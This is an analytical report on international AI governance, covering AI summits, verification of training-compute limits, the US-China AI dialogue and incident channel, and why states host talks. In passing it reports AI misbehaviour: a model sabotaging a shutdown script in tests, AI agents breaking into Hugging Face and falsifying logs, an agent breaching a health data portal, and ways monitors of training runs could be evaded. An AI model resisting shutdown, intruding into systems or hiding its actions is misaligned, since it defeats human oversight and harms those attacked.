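So there are laws to enforce, though they are weaker than Spielkamp suggests. His claim that talks take the place of enforcement is harder to support, because it implies that governments would enforce more if they talked less. In the EU, slow enforcement has other causes. By autumn 2026 the Commission's AI Office had sent companies more than 30 requests for information, which can lead to investigations, but the full procedure usually takes months or years. Pandit thinks the office needs many more people and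 much more technical expertise. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement.

None of this would improve if European leaders skipped the talks. One episode suggests that the EU needs diplomacy to apply its own law. ZDFheute reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, which tests the most important models itself, waited months for access because the United States had briefly stopped their export. An official conceded that this could happen again.

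Germany fits the objection somewhat better. EU law required it to name its supervisory authorities by August 2025, but its cabinet approved the necessary bill only in February 2026 (Henrich, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch criticised the missed deadline and the government's decision not to use its freedom to set stricter rules in areas such as worker protection. Seven months later Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. The delay is some evidence of his government's priorities, but it probably had little effect on frontier models, which the Commission supervises.

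A more modest version of the objection is easier to defend. Signing a call takes a leader almost no effort and looks like action. In the Norwegian-Finnish text, the signatories ask companies for "mandatory" tests, yet only a government can make a test mandatory. The signatories could do so in their own markets without waiting for the UN, but they did not promise to. The Paris Call left a similar gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised to be able to shut their systems down, but the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

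### What waiting costs

Three years after Bletchley, António Guterres asked governments at Bridgetown to begin discussing a framework and said that they were too often "playing catch-up". Mia Mottley said that "the horse has already bolted from the stables", dpa-AFX reported.

There were many meetings during the three years. In about six weeks of summer 2026, G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies in Évian and the UN opened its Global Dialogue, according to Brookings. At a conference in Shanghai in July, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, also presented his plan for an international organisation for AI cooperation.

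Delay matters most if it makes later verification harder, and Scher and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive checks. Over time, AI chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see superintelligence as a strategic prize may build secret facilities.

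Their clearest argument is that algorithms keep improving, so researchers can train a model of a given ability with less and less computation. The paper puts the historical saving at a factor of three each year. If that rate held for the three years from Bletchley to Bridgetown, the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 27. To monitor the same abilities, inspectors would then have to watch computer clusters one twenty-seventh the size. After enough years, they would have to watch ordinary consumer machines, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

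This is a good reason to want verification early. It counts against the talks only if governments would otherwise have used the time better, and it seems unlikely that they would have used it to agree a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they want does not exist, and no government withdrew an offer of inspections to attend a summit. The talks could still delay domestic laws, which a parliament can pass without the consent of the United States or China. A government that puts off a bill until after the next summit loses months it could have used.

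### What a verified agreement would contain

The critics disagree about the remedy. Spielkamp wants regulators and courts to use the powers they have. Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement, with commentary, to show what governments would have to accept if they wanted promises they could check. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In their view, even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the agreement.

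Because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and the use of more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it beforehand and hand over all the code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

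Developers have already exceeded the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the authorities could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But the factor of three applies here too, so an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, though it describes banning research as controversial and normally a bad idea.

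To check compliance, the parties would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. No one could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Governments would also use satellite images, whistleblower reports, interviews with researchers and inspections of suspected sites. States that stayed out would lose access to the chips. The parties would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

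A technical body would run the system under a council that at first had only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because no agreement could work without those two. But each could veto the technical body's decisions, so that body would be in a weak position if it suspected one of them. In that case, the draft relies on the two governments to watch each other with their own inspectors and intelligence services.

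In the earlier example, the tracking and inspections would raise d and the sanctions would supply F. The authors admit that the drawbacks would be serious. Society would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. The authors do not expect states to accept everything at once, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations as political support grows. This brings them closer to the summits' defenders than the rest of their draft suggests, although they see the early steps as useful mainly because verification would follow.

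### Whether calls build a demand for verification

Supporters of the Norwegian-Finnish call can answer that somebody has to ask for inspectors before governments will create them. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, said he signed partly because of the need to keep finding practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries. The Sonntagsblatt commentary *Warum wir eine globale Kontrollinstanz für Künstliche Intelligenz brauchen* (2026) similarly argues that because countries' aims and rules differ so much, politicians, scientists and companies first have to meet and compare them.

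The texts' wording partly supports this reply. At Bletchley in 2023, governments promised policies of their own choosing. By September 2026, leaders from 20 countries had asked for an institution that could check on developers, and Guterres welcomed their request. Six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris Call at its launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. American developers that had signed accepted some independent testing, although their own government had not joined.

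It is less clear that earlier talks produced this demand. The Norwegian-Finnish text refers to AI systems that broke into computers and to warnings from scientists and executives, and Støre gave the companies' concerns as his reason for acting. Without the July attack on Hugging Face, fewer leaders might have signed. The summits may have helped by making independent evaluation familiar, so that a proposal was ready when the incidents occurred.

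The demand for verification also comes mostly from governments that have little for an inspector to examine. The United States and China signed the New Delhi declaration, which contained voluntary initiatives, but did not sign the call issued seven months later, which mentioned verification. The two texts differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the mention of verification was the reason, but it is what the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

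The signatories could still affect the race without those two governments. They could close their markets to any model that had not passed an independent test, which would penalize developers in California even without Washington's consent. The call does not commit them to do this.

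## The case against verified limits on AI

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so inspectors would have to do much of their work there. Some American analysts think Washington should refuse to admit them. They argue that nobody could verify a limit on AI, and that even a verifiable limit would harm the United States. Better monitoring technology might make verification possible. Whether a limit would harm the United States depends on how far ahead American developers are and how dangerous AI is regardless of who controls it.

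In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call multilateral AI frameworks "a diversion at best" and argue that the United States should deny China and its allies as much AI technology as it can. They wrote the paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that works on defence and nuclear strategy. Other sceptics see value in talks but expect little beyond them. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of the US-China summit in September 2026 might be close to the most that the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

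### What the United States might lose

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. They argue that American law would hold American companies to the terms, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. Inspections would weaken this objection but not remove it, because somebody also has to act on what inspectors find. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it and lacked the will to stop it.

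They also argue that China, which is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, gains whenever everyone slows down. This could be true even if nobody cheated. Suppose both countries obeyed a ceiling somewhat above what either can build today. American developers would reach it first and stop, and Chinese developers would catch up about six months later, if Scher and colleagues' estimate of the gap is right.

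How much that would hurt the United States depends on how much its lead matters. If the main danger is a rival with better AI, six months could matter a lot. The lead matters less if developers might lose control of their own systems, a danger for which Dodge and Hochberg cite evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg call controlling the spread of such technology "incredibly important", yet they recommend going as fast as possible, arguing that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. A better AI may work against a hostile government's AI, but it does not help a developer that cannot control its own systems.

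Vice President J.D. Vance made the economic case at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign the closing statement. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity," not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He objected to the burden of rules, whether or not anyone could verify compliance. Three months later, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on AI exports two days before it would have taken effect, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation.

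By November 2026 President Donald Trump had changed part of this policy and no longer rejected every joint limit on AI. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his administration calls superintelligence, but he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump did not say what the guardrails would cover, when the two governments would negotiate them or how anyone would check them.

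### Why honest states may refuse inspectors

Dodge and Hochberg say little about why nobody could verify limits. They list what countries compete over in AI, including computing time, engineering talent and electricity, and say that none of it is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". That paragraph cites no technical study, and they disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote that part of the article. Political scientists have given better reasons to doubt that limits could be verified.

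In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though both would save money, because inspections can reveal too much. The access a state needs to be sure that its rival is complying can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley applies their argument to AI and notes that the problem is worst where inspectors have to enter places where people do both permitted and prohibited work.

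An agreement on verified limits is possible only if the inspecting state can be satisfied with access that the inspected state can grant without endangering itself. If satellite photographs are enough to count missiles, little access is needed and both sides can accept it. If inspectors can rule out a weapons programme only by opening every room in a laboratory, the access needed may be more than the inspected state can safely grant, and an honest state may then turn inspectors away just as a cheating one would.

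Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why some technologies meet this condition more easily than others. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access to tell them apart, which raises n. When a technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces, inspectors see more secrets unrelated to the agreement, which lowers m. Agreements are hardest to reach when both are true. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets.

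Both arguments apply differently to AI chips, training runs and finished models. A finished model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| | What an outsider can see | What is hard to tell apart | What close inspection could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Data centres, their power supply and cooling, sales by a few large makers | Commercial, scientific and military use of the same cluster | How fast a state can mobilise computing power, and where its bottlenecks are |
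| Training runs | Heavy use of many linked chips | The purpose of the run | A developer's methods and schedule |
| Model weights | Almost nothing, since they are files | Harmless and harmful use of the same model | The model itself, which a thief could copy |

A limit on the size of training runs avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because inspectors only need to know how much computation a run used, not whether the customer is a hospital or an army. But the limit also restricts harmless civilian work.

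Limits on how people use finished models have no such workaround. Dodge and Hochberg write that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. The journal edition of their article adds an example from June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its latest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. The reported reason was that researchers at Amazon had got around the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg object that users can get around the safeguards of any leading language model fairly easily, so no developer could meet the standard.

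### What monitoring could detect in 2026

Daley, of Western University in Canada, considers how to verify an agreement between the United States and China on large training runs. Each country would have to declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. Developers could continue, but neither government would be taken by surprise. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site if they did not match.

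Monitors could observe much of a large training run. It needs many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is ready. Data centres are visible, and an agreement could compel their operators to hand over logs. Chips could also use cryptography to confirm how their owners had used them without revealing training details.

The monitors would also miss things. A government might hide a cluster, or a developer might split a run among firms in several countries. Scher and colleagues warned that better algorithms might allow a training run below the threshold to produce a dangerous ability. Reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computation when they answer a question. If monitors discover a run only after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

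Countries could hide chips from inspectors, since buyers already evade export controls. Dodge and Hochberg report that in February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They take this as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI agreement. Yet they want stricter export controls on chips, cloud access and chips already in circulation, and to enforce these controls officials would have to trace the same things. If better policing would make export controls work, some of it would also help inspectors. It would not be enough, because the United States can monitor sales by American companies but needs China's consent to count the chips that China makes for itself.

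Better monitoring brings back Coe and Vaynman's problem. Even from summary reports, a rival could learn how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is, particularly by combining them with satellite images, power use and hiring data. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with stronger AI. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears such analysis hands over less data, so its rival becomes less certain of compliance and asks for more access, which increases the first state's fear. In the condition above, technology that lowers n can also lower m.

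Daley's remedy is *filterability*, meaning that monitors could extract evidence of compliance without the secrets around it, and the inspected state could check what they had taken. He says it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole agreement. Daley wants government agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to test candidate systems in short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. In 2026, some components existed, but no complete system had passed such a test.

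Even after further tests, officials would have to decide how much doubt their government should accept, including how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability. Daley warns that opponents can describe every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this when they argue from leaky export controls that enforcement is impossible. Supporters can make the opposite mistake and treat a promising laboratory result as a working inspection system.

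On this evidence, the claim that nobody could verify limits is too strong for large training runs at known data centres, where records and chip counts could reveal a good deal. The claim is nearly right for the use of finished models. No inspector could prove that a hidden run had not taken place somewhere. Daley also assumes, without arguing for it, that both governments would want an agreement. A government that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to warn its rival, however good the monitors are. The technical reply therefore does not answer Dodge and Hochberg's argument about the American lead.

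### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to exchange views and warnings, but not to any limits that anyone could verify. In November 2023, both sides authorised talks on AI when Xi met President Joe Biden in Woodside, California. The talks opened in Switzerland in 2024 and went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended said that the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that Beijing naturally viewed American proposals for limits as "a trap". Dodge and Hochberg view Chinese proposals in much the same way. The talks in Switzerland count somewhat against their claim that Beijing strongly prefers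 arms control on AI, because Chinese officials showed little interest when Washington raised the risks.

In November 2024, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The dialogue then lapsed until spring 2026, when officials revived the idea of an emergency channel after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments.

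Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a new AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry counted an exchange at those talks as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry placed the dialogue under the existing trade consultations, with Bessent and He in charge, Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government announced the dialogue and the channel in its own words.

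Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the meetings the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026).

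| | American version, as InfoCom and Berkowitz report it | Chinese version, as Xinhua and Global Times report it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | To help de-escalate serious incidents | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November, or before the end of November |

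The difference in name probably matters little, but the difference over incidents could cause trouble, because the Chinese version has no threshold and the American version's only threshold is the word "serious". If Beijing expected a warning about an intrusion that Washington considered minor, it might take American silence for concealment.

Neither government has defined a trigger. Bessent mentioned runaway AI agents and non-state groups as risks on which he wanted a common understanding, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning whenever an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental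 cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo's threshold would produce far more warnings than Chan's, including some about intrusions that did no damage.

The two governments have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks the work needs technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. He also thinks each government must first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, so that it has warnings to pass on. In mid-2026 no US federal law required such reports. Even a company that wants to report an incident may learn of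 it late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and emergency communication. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

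It is unclear whether officials held the November session, but Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he announced the guardrails.

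The most specific result was the understanding, which Bessent described on television, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This covers more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains it. It would also be extremely hard to verify. An inspector would have to study each side's command systems to learn whether an officer makes a decision or merely approves a machine's recommendation, and few armed forces would give a rival that access. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machines.

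### Direct talks and third-party hosts

Rivals have good reasons to discuss incidents without a third government present. A warning may reveal a flaw in a company's model or a weakness in a state's network, and each additional participant could exploit it. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman's argument also applies here, because a state can safely disclose less to a large audience than to a single rival.

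Direct talks also allow Bessent and He to link AI to other issues. Reuters' *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026) reported that their September package included a tariff cut on $30 billion of goods. A summit host has nothing comparable to offer. But this link exposes the AI dialogue to every trade dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes possible Chinese retaliation for the November chip limits and a trade truce that runs only until January. If the truce fails, the same officials will be responsible for the AI dialogue and fighting over tariffs and chips.

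Trump also benefits politically because he can agree on guardrails that apply, in his words, to "the two of us" while still opposing global regulation. Other governments cannot vote on the terms or claim the same treatment.

Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but nothing in the September announcements obliges Washington or Beijing to warn third countries about such incidents. A summit host could try to extend the arrangement by proposing a common definition of a serious incident and a list of contacts in other capitals. Governments could use both without learning what the United States and China tell each other in private.

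Any later limit on training would depend even more on other states. Daley treats his two-country agreement as a simplification, because chips, cloud services and parts of a training run may be in other countries. The Singapore fraud case and the new American rule on overseas data centres show how much can happen outside the United States and China. A host that brought these other countries together could negotiate inventories and access, which Washington and Beijing cannot grant on their behalf.

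The choice of host would matter. Dodge and Hochberg see the Chinese premier's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules in Beijing's favour, and Beijing might suspect a close American ally of favouring Washington. A government acceptable to both sides might start with the joint testing that Daley recommends. It could offer one of its own data centres and invite American and Chinese engineers to try to deceive the monitoring equipment and extract secrets from the equipment's reports. Neither country would have to open its own laboratories or accept a limit before the tests began.

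## Why states host talks without binding themselves

Governments have readily volunteered to host summits since 2023, even though hosting costs money and risks public embarrassment. Some want to reduce a shared risk. They may also want standing abroad, investment, influence over rules that other countries will write, or something to show voters. None of these motives explains why the resulting agreements have stayed voluntary. A government might avoid a binding agreement even if it cared only about safety, or seek a treaty if it cared only about prestige, since a treaty would bring more prestige.

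### Why governments want to host

Britain's leaders have explained their reasons most often. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said he had called the Bletchley meeting because leaders had a responsibility to address the dangers of AI, however difficult that was. Five months earlier, he had also said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (UK government, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The UK government announced the summit and global companies' expansion of their AI work in the country in the same press release.

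The idea of a British AI summit is older than the government's worry about extreme risks. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace it to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 proposed holding a meeting in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI. The committee thought that many hopes and fears about AI, including the prospect of superintelligence, were out of step with reality. It wanted a "realistic role" for a country that invested far less in AI than the United States or China. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks the United States' influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. Sunak's later concern about extreme risks could still have been sincere, since a worried government with so few other tools might well call a meeting.

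Andy Burnham, the prime minister in 2026, has similar plans for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He told the UN in September that Britain would be an "honest broker", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check on developers, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global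 AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027, though Gill had said December.

An international agreement on AI would also help Burnham's government with voters, even if it had no effect on the models. A cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. IBTimes UK reported that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes autumn budget plans for £165 million to protect against AI-enabled biological threats and £10 million a year to study what AI will do to jobs.

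King Charles III himself brought AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 and to Buckingham Palace on 4 December, when they launched ten principles for responsible AI. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI said in Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* that the king can do this partly because of royal glamour and partly because Britain is an AI pioneer that isn't competing with the United States and China. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says Britain has sought a central role in the discussion because it can't match either country in computing power or number of developers. The newspaper also notes that the executives helped write the principles, which are not intended as the basis for regulation.

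France had more to gain commercially. On the eve of the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of mostly private investment in French AI over the following years, much of it for data centres. The United Arab Emirates accounted for 30 to 50 billion and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield for 20 billion. Macron compared the total to Stargate, an American plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, after allowing for the size of the country. At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU would try to mobilise 200 billion euros.

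These sums are promises too, and no outside body checks whether the money arrives. It is also hard to say how much of this investment the summit attracted. France has plenty of nuclear electricity to offer data centres, so some investors would probably have come anyway and timed their announcements for the summit, though Macron still got the publicity. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) see the same priorities across the rich democracies that year, when governments turned from joint work on safety to national plans for growth and technological independence. By November 2026, after a series of hacking incidents, Macron was asking companies for independent safety tests. France's reasons for hosting had changed within two years, so evidence about one French meeting is of little use for explaining the next.

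India also used its summit to attract business. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written in New Delhi that week, calls the event "a monument to India's AI ambitions". Officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and trade show, and posters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi appeared every few hundred metres. Exhibitors presented models trained on Indian data and hosted in India to show that the country could rely less on American and Chinese technology. The government also presented India to developing countries as an alternative partner. Automation could take work from India's outsourcing industry, so the government has reason to fear job losses and dependence on foreign technology at least as much as losing control of an AI model.

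China has competed for the same partners. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping called it an answer to "the call of the Global South". He also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape AI rules outside the UN system. Yet UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the founders promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

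InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) connects WAICO to American limits on chip exports. In Shanghai, Xi objected to governments stretching national security to cover AI, and at the same conference Huawei showed a system that links many chips for training large models. Countries that joined WAICO could become customers as well as diplomatic allies. China has gone further legally than the other hosts, because the agreement creates an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent seat. But the organisation's published aims are only that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, so states, including China, can bind themselves to it without accepting any restraint on their own AI.

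A host may even want influence so that it can make binding limits less likely. The United States in effect used its role this way in 2026, when it hosted a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina and every member endorsed its non-binding Carolina Principles. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the principles include regulating AI sector by sector and avoiding new regulatory bodies for it.

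Switzerland's motives are harder to document. Geneva hosts the UN's European headquarters and the International Telecommunication Union, and the 2027 summit would help the city remain a place where governments discuss technology, especially now that Shanghai has a rival body. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, a notice for a panel at a finance and technology conference, praises the city's "unmatched multilateral infrastructure" and expects the summit to turn declarations into lasting frameworks, but it is advertising and doesn't show what the Swiss government intends. Chatham House, a more independent source, gives a reason for Swiss interest by listing Switzerland with Singapore and Brazil as states that can build consensus, though it expects them to do so in small expert meetings rather than at big summits.

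Norway and Finland, which launched their joint call after warnings from AI company staff, have no leading frontier developers. Norway has since made the safety of advanced AI its main priority for 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The ministers who heard this plan also adopted a statement that their region relies too much on a few technology providers. A few days later Norway and Britain signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers computing infrastructure, new chips, military AI and safety testing, and states that it creates no rights or obligations. Norway therefore has industrial interests in AI, but they don't explain why it asked for an institution that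 could enable verification, since it could have pursued data centres and chips without one.

Barbados probably stood to gain less commercially than the other hosts but more in influence. Mia Mottley had already launched the Bridgetown Initiative, a 2022 plan to make climate and development finance work better for vulnerable countries. AI poses a similar problem for a small island, because the models come from elsewhere and it has little power over how companies build them. WAM reported that Guterres told the summit a UN-supported network for building AI skills now had 27 centres in five regions. He also promoted his proposed fund for the same purpose. A country like Barbados could hope to benefit from both.

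### What a binding limit would cost the host

Governments often worry first about their own companies. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak argued against rushing to regulate because encouraging innovation had served Britain well, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, contrasted his activity abroad with this light touch at home, which it attributed to enthusiasm for AI's opportunities. France, whose start-up Mistral was a few months old, acted on similar concerns in November 2023, the month of the summit. It joined Germany and Italy in asking the EU to let developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

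Britain has fewer frontier developers to protect, but its AI Security Institute depends on the goodwill of foreign ones. In October 2026 the institute had "once again" received access to major models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The wording suggests that access had lapsed. Ministers may fear that a strict law would make companies or Washington less cooperative. But a law could instead secure access by giving the institute a right to test any model sold in Britain. That would work only if the British market mattered enough for companies to comply, and Ritchie and colleagues doubt that Britain has the EU's power to make them do so.

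Restraint by a host is less useful when the leading powers don't take part. A host that limited its own developers while American and Chinese companies carried on would bear all the losses and remove little of the risk. Boursorama's *Le Royaume-Uni veut faire avancer la supervision de l'IA au G20* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected international oversight, which he thinks would reduce American sovereignty, slow American AI and help China. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States also stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, partly because of its concerns about South Africa as host. Hosts can't count on the United States to attend, let alone consent. This is a strong reason for a host not to limit training on its own, but a weaker reason not to require tests of the models that people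 at home use, because those tests protect them whatever other countries do.

Secrecy makes the two leading powers wary of inspectors, and it matters to middle-sized hosts too. Under their statement of intent, Britain and Norway plan to look for military AI systems they could develop and test together, and inspectors might have to go near that work. Even the British institute that does the checking has secrets, since it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

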